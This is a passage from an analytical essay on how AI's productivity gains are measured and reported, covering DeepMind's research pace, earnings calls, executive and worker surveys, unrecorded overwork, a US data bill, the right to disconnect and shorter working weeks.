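In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

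AI can write most of a laboratory's code without making its research much faster. If writing code takes up 30% of a project and AI makes that five times as fast, the project takes 76% as long as before, so it goes about 1.3 times as fast. If researchers then wait for computers to finish their experiments, they may gain nothing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites Jones for the same argument about research in general, that the steps which are hard to improve limit the gains from using AI on the others. The share of code that AI writes measures volume, as a count of pull requests does, and is a poor guide to how much useful research came out.

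AI may still have contributed even if the index holds steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs ever more work to keep the same pace, and AI may be supplying the extra work. Researchers may also have spent some of the time AI saved them on rest or on ideas that failed.

In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). His remark and the October report could both be right if AI's help had only offset the growing difficulty of research, or if AI had become much more useful in the weeks between. But the October report relied on a measured trend, while an executive's judgement of what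 caused a success is open to the same errors as the developers' estimates in METR's first trial. His remark deserves less weight until DeepMind publishes figures to go with it.

A fair test would hold computing power fixed, randomly assign teams to newer or older AI tools, record everyone's actual hours, and compare how far each team got on the same research problem. METR's small pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 came close. Everyone had the same eight hours, so those with the newer model couldn't get further by working longer. They could still have worked at a faster pace, and the single well-defined task didn't test the choice of what to study.

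### Why capability benchmarks are unaffected

A benchmark counts how many of a fixed set of problems an AI model solves. Nobody works alongside the model during the test, so its score can't rise because a person skipped lunch or answered messages at night. The score would be the same even if every reported productivity gain turned out to come from overwork.

Engineers who work 90 hours a week may finish the next model months earlier. A forecaster who extends the rise in benchmark scores is assuming that these engineers, or the AI tools that help them, can keep up that pace. How hard people work also affects benchmarks that rate a task by how long it takes a person. If the people who were timed hurried, the task will look shorter than it would at an ordinary working pace.

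Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to the economy, because a model can score well on them and still produce work that needs correcting, as Epoch AI found with its own staff's tasks. Forecasting growth from a benchmark score requires an estimate of how much human time the model will save in real jobs, and an error about workers' effort can enter the forecast through that estimate.

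## How the error shapes public judgement of AI's benefits and harms

Most people learn about AI's effect on productivity from companies, surveys and news reports, and a reported gain can lose its qualifications each time it is repeated. The firm in the ten-worker example could truthfully announce that output per employee rose 25% after it introduced AI. Its chief executive might repeat the figure to investors, the tool's vendor might advertise it, and a reporter might write that AI makes people 25% more productive. A politician could then cite the article to argue for AI subsidies or to warn about jobs. None of them would know about the unpaid hours, or that efficiency rose by only 3.5%.

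### What executives tell investors and researchers

Companies often don't explain what they mean by productivity. *What Corporate America Is Saying About AI Adoption On Earnings Calls* quotes Meta as telling investors that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents. Longer hours would also raise output per engineer. The bank Northern Trust, quoted in the same article, put its productivity for 2025 at about 4% of its expenses, so it was apparently describing a cost saving.

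The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (July 2026) examined how common talk of AI productivity has become on earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. It searched about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 listed US firms between 2000 and 2025 for sentences about productivity, then used a language model to classify them. The share of these sentences that also mentioned AI rose from 1.5% in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6% three years later, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

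About 95% of the AI sentences were about gains that executives expected in the future, compared with 74% of the other productivity sentences. So by the end of 2025, fewer than one productivity sentence in a hundred described something AI had already achieved. A listener could easily miss this, because a confident forecast sounds much like a reported result on a call.

Aakash Kalyani, one of the researchers, said that the team trusts what firms do over what they say, and that firms that speak well of AI have also increased their investment (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*). This suggests that the executives believe what they say, but they could still be wrong about the size of the gain.

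Executives report much smaller gains from AI in the past than they expect in the future. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Asked how AI had affected sales per employee over the previous three years, 89% reported no effect, and the average reported gain was 0.29%. The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

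The survey is more representative than the earnings calls, and the executives who answered it did not have to impress investors. But 31% of the firms surveyed did not use AI. If all of those reported no effect, then about 84% of the firms that used AI also reported none. Ma cites a figure, apparently from this survey, that about 90% of executives believe AI has not yet boosted productivity, but does not mention the non-users.

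The averages are also rough because executives chose from ranges, and Yotzov and colleagues counted any gain above 5% as 7.5%. About 12% of executives expected a gain above 5%. If they had 15% in mind, the average forecast would be 2.3% instead of 1.4%. The surveyed executives have predicted their own sales and staff numbers well a year ahead, which the researchers take as a reason to trust their forecasts about AI. However, executives can't check those forecasts against their accounts as they can a sales forecast, because accounts don't show what sales would have been without AI.

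Neither source measures hours or effort, so neither can separate a better tool from harder work.

### Who says AI saves time

Senior people usually report larger time savings from AI than their staff do. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people, 60% of leaders who regularly used AI said it saved them at least a full workday a week. The figure was 52% for managers and 42% for white-collar employees who don't manage anyone.

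In autumn 2025, Section, an AI consulting firm, surveyed 5,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. More than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while two-thirds of non-managers said it saved them less than two hours, according to OODAloop. SmarterX reports that 40% of non-managers said it saved them no time.

The two surveys disagree more about ordinary employees than about executives. BCG's figures cover only regular users, who made up 74% of its non-managers. If nobody else saved a day, about 31% of all non-managers did, which is still hard to reconcile with Section's results. BCG ran its survey later, when the tools were better, and included countries such as India where people use AI more.

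The executives' figures are also somewhat doubtful. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. To save eight hours in that time, an executive would have to do 9.5 hours' work in 1.5 hours. Some people may manage this on some tasks, but it is unlikely to be typical. Executives may also overlook the time their staff spend checking drafts.

Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed about 3,000 American employees, who were more positive than executives about AI's effect on productivity over the past three years but less positive about the next three. The employees expected a further gain of 0.9%, compared with 2.3% among US executives. These results are too mixed to conclude that bosses exaggerate and workers know the truth. The two groups did not necessarily work at the same firms, as Fortune (2026) points out, so some of the difference may be due to their employers.

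People also judge AI use in their organisation differently from AI use in their own work. In an Asana survey of 1,000 Australians, executives rated their organisation's use of AI at 75 out of 100 and workers rated it at 58, with a wider gap at large companies (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress*). A worker who saves an hour a day may still give her company a low mark if its AI projects are badly run. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* found that the benefits seemed greater in individual tasks than across workplaces.

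### Benefits and harms that people overlook

The public overestimates AI's benefits when a reported gain includes unpaid effort, and underestimates them when AI makes work easier or better without increasing how much gets done. For example, a doctor who sees the same number of patients but no longer writes notes at home has gained a great deal, even though her clinic's output per recorded hour is unchanged.

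Employers tend to treat saved time that employees keep for themselves as waste. BCG warns chief executives that saved time "leaks out of the organization" unless they track it and reinvest it. An employee who uses that hour to go home at five might call it the main benefit of AI. In BCG's survey, 67% of regular users said they had enjoyed their work more since adopting AI, although 41% reported more mental strain. Leaders were more likely than other employees to report both.

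The figures can also miss improvements in quality. In the same survey, 60% of respondents said AI had raised the bar for what counts as good enough. If an analyst writes the same four reports a month but makes them more thorough, a count of reports misses both the improvement and any extra effort she puts in to meet the higher standard.

Companies can miss some productivity gains when prices fall. Serdar Ozkan, another of the St. Louis Fed researchers, told Lichtenberg that whatever AI makes abundant will probably become less valuable. Suppose a studio sells 100 animations a month for $1,000 each, and AI lets the same staff make 200, but competition halves the price. Revenue per employee stays the same, although each worker produces twice as much and customers get twice as much for their money. National statisticians adjust for price changes, so the gain is missing from their figures only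 if they fail to measure the fall in price.

Discussion of AI's harms is mostly about unemployment. Half of Americans fear that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Ma cites. In July 2026 the chair of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, told Congress that AI "hasn't displaced workers" so far and had made them a bit more productive. Both claims could be true even if people were working much harder.

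In the ten-worker example, the two people who lost their jobs count as unemployed until they find new ones. The eight who stayed work a combined 48 unrecorded hours a week, more than a full-time job, and unemployment figures don't include those hours.

People can also blame AI for harm it didn't cause, and "AI washing" by employers encourages this. Ma's team found that announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts have both become more frequent, and he thinks this reflects a deliberate strategy. But any two things that become more common over the same five years will appear related. Overwork was increasing in Britain long before generative AI, so a further rise isn't enough to show that AI is the cause.

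### Sellers and critics

Companies that sell AI want to report large gains, and listed companies that buy it want to justify the expense. The companies that report problems with AI often sell something too. Glean, which sells AI tools for finding a company's internal information, reports that workers at "context-rich" organisations are 64% less likely to feel worn out by AI (Glean). Its products are meant to supply that context. Employee-monitoring companies such as Hubstaff and ActivTrak also benefit when employers worry.

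Consultancies benefit from the view that AI works but companies use it badly. BCG reports that 53% of people at companies that redesign their work or build new products with AI save at least a day a week, compared with 31% at companies that only hand out tools, and it recommends redesign. But enthusiasts may give higher ratings to everything about their employer, including the time they save, which could explain the gap.

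Critics have their own incentives. A union can recruit members who fear overwork, and a politician can blame software for layoffs that have other causes. Academics and journalists get more attention for a memorable term like "workslop" than for a small average effect. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* says in its headline that most of the saved time "is being thrown away", although the Workday survey it describes put the share lost to rework at less than half.

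This is a reason to check who answered, exactly what they were asked, and whether the sponsor published the results it didn't want, but it doesn't show that a figure is wrong.

### What a fair report of a gain would include

A company could avoid most of these errors by recording six things before and after it introduces a tool, preferably also for similar teams that don't have it yet.

| What to record | How to measure it | Error if the company leaves it out |
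|---|---|---|
| True hours | Short time diaries that include evenings and breaks | Unpaid work looks like efficiency |
| Effort | The same questions on pace, deadlines and pauses each time | A faster pace, or more rest, goes unnoticed |
| Quality | Errors, complaints and ratings by people who don't know which work involved AI | Worse work counts in full, and better work gets no credit |
| Rework by others | Time that reviewers and recipients spend on a sample of the work | One person's saving hides another's loss |
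| Headcount | Employees and contractors, with the reasons people left | A staff cut or outsourcing looks like automation |
| Persistence | The same measurements after three months and a year | A burst of effort looks permanent, or a slow start looks like failure |

The report should also give the cost of the tool and its version.

The ten-worker firm could then state that eight people now make what ten used to, working 46 hours a week instead of 40 and reporting a somewhat faster pace. It could add that output per hour worked has risen by 8.7% and that the gain in efficiency is probably smaller than that. It couldn't honestly give the gain as exactly 3.5%, because surveys can't measure effort that precisely.

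Employers who object to the expense could measure only a few teams. Two weeks of diaries from those teams would cost little compared with a large software contract. If employers worry that competitors would learn from the results, they could publish percentages without revealing their sales.

A more serious objection is that detailed records of hours and pace would give managers a new way to pressure employees. Jiang and colleagues found longer hours in jobs where AI made monitoring easier. To limit this risk, an outside researcher could hold the individual answers and give the company only team averages, which would also give employees less reason to hide evening work or rest.

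### The AI DATA Act

US senators Mark Kelly, Jim Banks and Todd Young introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (AI DATA Act), a bill proposing better national figures, on 10 June 2026. The Senate referred it to its labour committee, and it appears to have gone no further.

The bill would require a monthly survey of hiring, job openings and departures, long-term studies of the same people, and quarterly figures on how firms' use of AI relates to changes in staffing. The labour and commerce departments would combine the results in an annual report. Some of the existing surveys have no explicit basis in law, which leaves them vulnerable, according to Senator Kelly's office (2026). Two former heads of the Bureau of Labor Statistics support the bill.

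Its most useful part for measuring overwork is a household survey of how people divide their time, which would have to cover the use of digital tools at work. Researchers could then compare how people who use AI and people who don't spend their evenings, instead of inferring exposure to AI from occupations as Jiang and colleagues did.

The bill does not mention effort, quality or rework, and its questions for businesses are mostly about jobs. Congress could fix much of this by adding a few questions about pace and deadlines, which the British surveys have asked about since 1992. The bill does not specify an amount of funding, so the surveys would depend on later budgets.

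A rival bill, the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), would make disclosure voluntary, sparing employers paperwork they might object to. But companies with flattering figures would be the most likely to disclose them. Even in New York's compulsory notices, no company admitted to automation in about a year.

### The right to disconnect

Thirteen EU countries have some form of right to disconnect, which protects employees who ignore work messages outside working hours. Eurofound, an EU agency, reports that one in five EU workers is contacted outside working hours several times a month. Among people contacted every day, 59% are stressed at work always or most of the time, compared with 17% of those never contacted.

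France has had a right-to-disconnect law since 2017, and 17% of its workers report being contacted about work outside working hours. The figure is 31% in the Netherlands and Sweden, which have no specific national rules. Eurofound warns that these two countries also have a tradition of flexible hours, so people there may regard an evening message as normal.

Regier (2026), in *Who Benefits From Right-to-Disconnect Legislation in Europe?*, made a better comparison by tracking well-being before and after five countries introduced their rules. She found modest average improvements where unions and other labour institutions were stronger. Men benefited more consistently than women, perhaps because women spent more of the freed time on housework and childcare. Her data end in 2022, so they can't show how the rules work for people who use AI agents.

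Such a right also does little to reduce the amount of work. Eurofound found that workload was the most direct cause of contact outside working hours, and Regier warns that people may have to fit the same work into less time. If the eight workers in the example stopped at 40 hours and still made 1,000 units, they would have to work 21% faster than they did before the tool arrived, instead of 5%. Output per true hour would then rise by the full 25%, even though the technology had not improved. The rule would have replaced extra hours, which show up in a diary, with extra effort, which is much harder to measure.

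Employers can reasonably object that some emergencies won't wait and that many people like to stop at four and finish after dinner. Most versions of the right can accommodate both, because they protect a person who doesn't answer without forbidding her to work. For the same reason, they wouldn't stop someone who is behind from checking on her agents at ten in the evening.

### Bargaining over AI

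If workload is the problem, workers need some influence over targets and staffing. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that privacy law isn't enough, because a system can handle personal data correctly and still set unreasonable targets. They want collective bargaining to cover the design and introduction of such systems. In their view, telling staff shortly before installation gives them no real influence.

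EU law sets no specific requirements to prevent psychosocial risks such as excessive pressure at work, according to *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that may address these risks. At the end of November, the commissioner responsible hoped it would be adopted in early December, with a chapter on management by algorithm.

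Employers and workers could agree on rules that outlast any one AI tool, such as a quarterly review of targets or a fixed share of saved time for staff. Such rules could address the objection employers might raise that negotiations take months while AI tools change every few weeks, and that a slower company will lose business to competitors. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation with workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. The result is encouraging, but three firms are very few, and the experiment tested consultation, which they consider inadequate, rather than bargaining.

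Bargaining would also produce information. Staff who know they will keep part of the saved time have a reason to report it accurately.

### Shorter weeks with measured output

Instead of dismissing two people, the ten-worker firm could have kept all ten on a 32-hour week at full pay. That is 320 hours a week, the same as eight people working 40 hours each. If output held steady, the firm might announce that AI had made an extra day off possible.

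It would be wrong because the tool raised efficiency by only 3.5%. People would have to work about 21% harder to make up the rest, much as the Preston weavers worked harder on their shorter day. *A right to disconnect as a necessary addition to working time reduction* (2026) argues that shorter official hours may achieve little unless workloads also fall and work stays out of people's free time.

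No published trial appears to combine AI tools, a shorter week and good measures of output and effort. A useful trial would give every team the same tools and randomly assign some teams to shorter hours at the same pay. Researchers would then track output, quality, actual hours and pace for at least a year. If output held up and people worked no faster, the productivity gain would be genuine.

Employers may worry that customers need service five days a week, that equipment would stand idle, and that a day off would be hard to take back once people are used to it. Staggered days off would help with the first two problems. To address the third, a firm could shorten the week only by the time the tool has been shown to save, which would be about 80 minutes in the ten-worker example.
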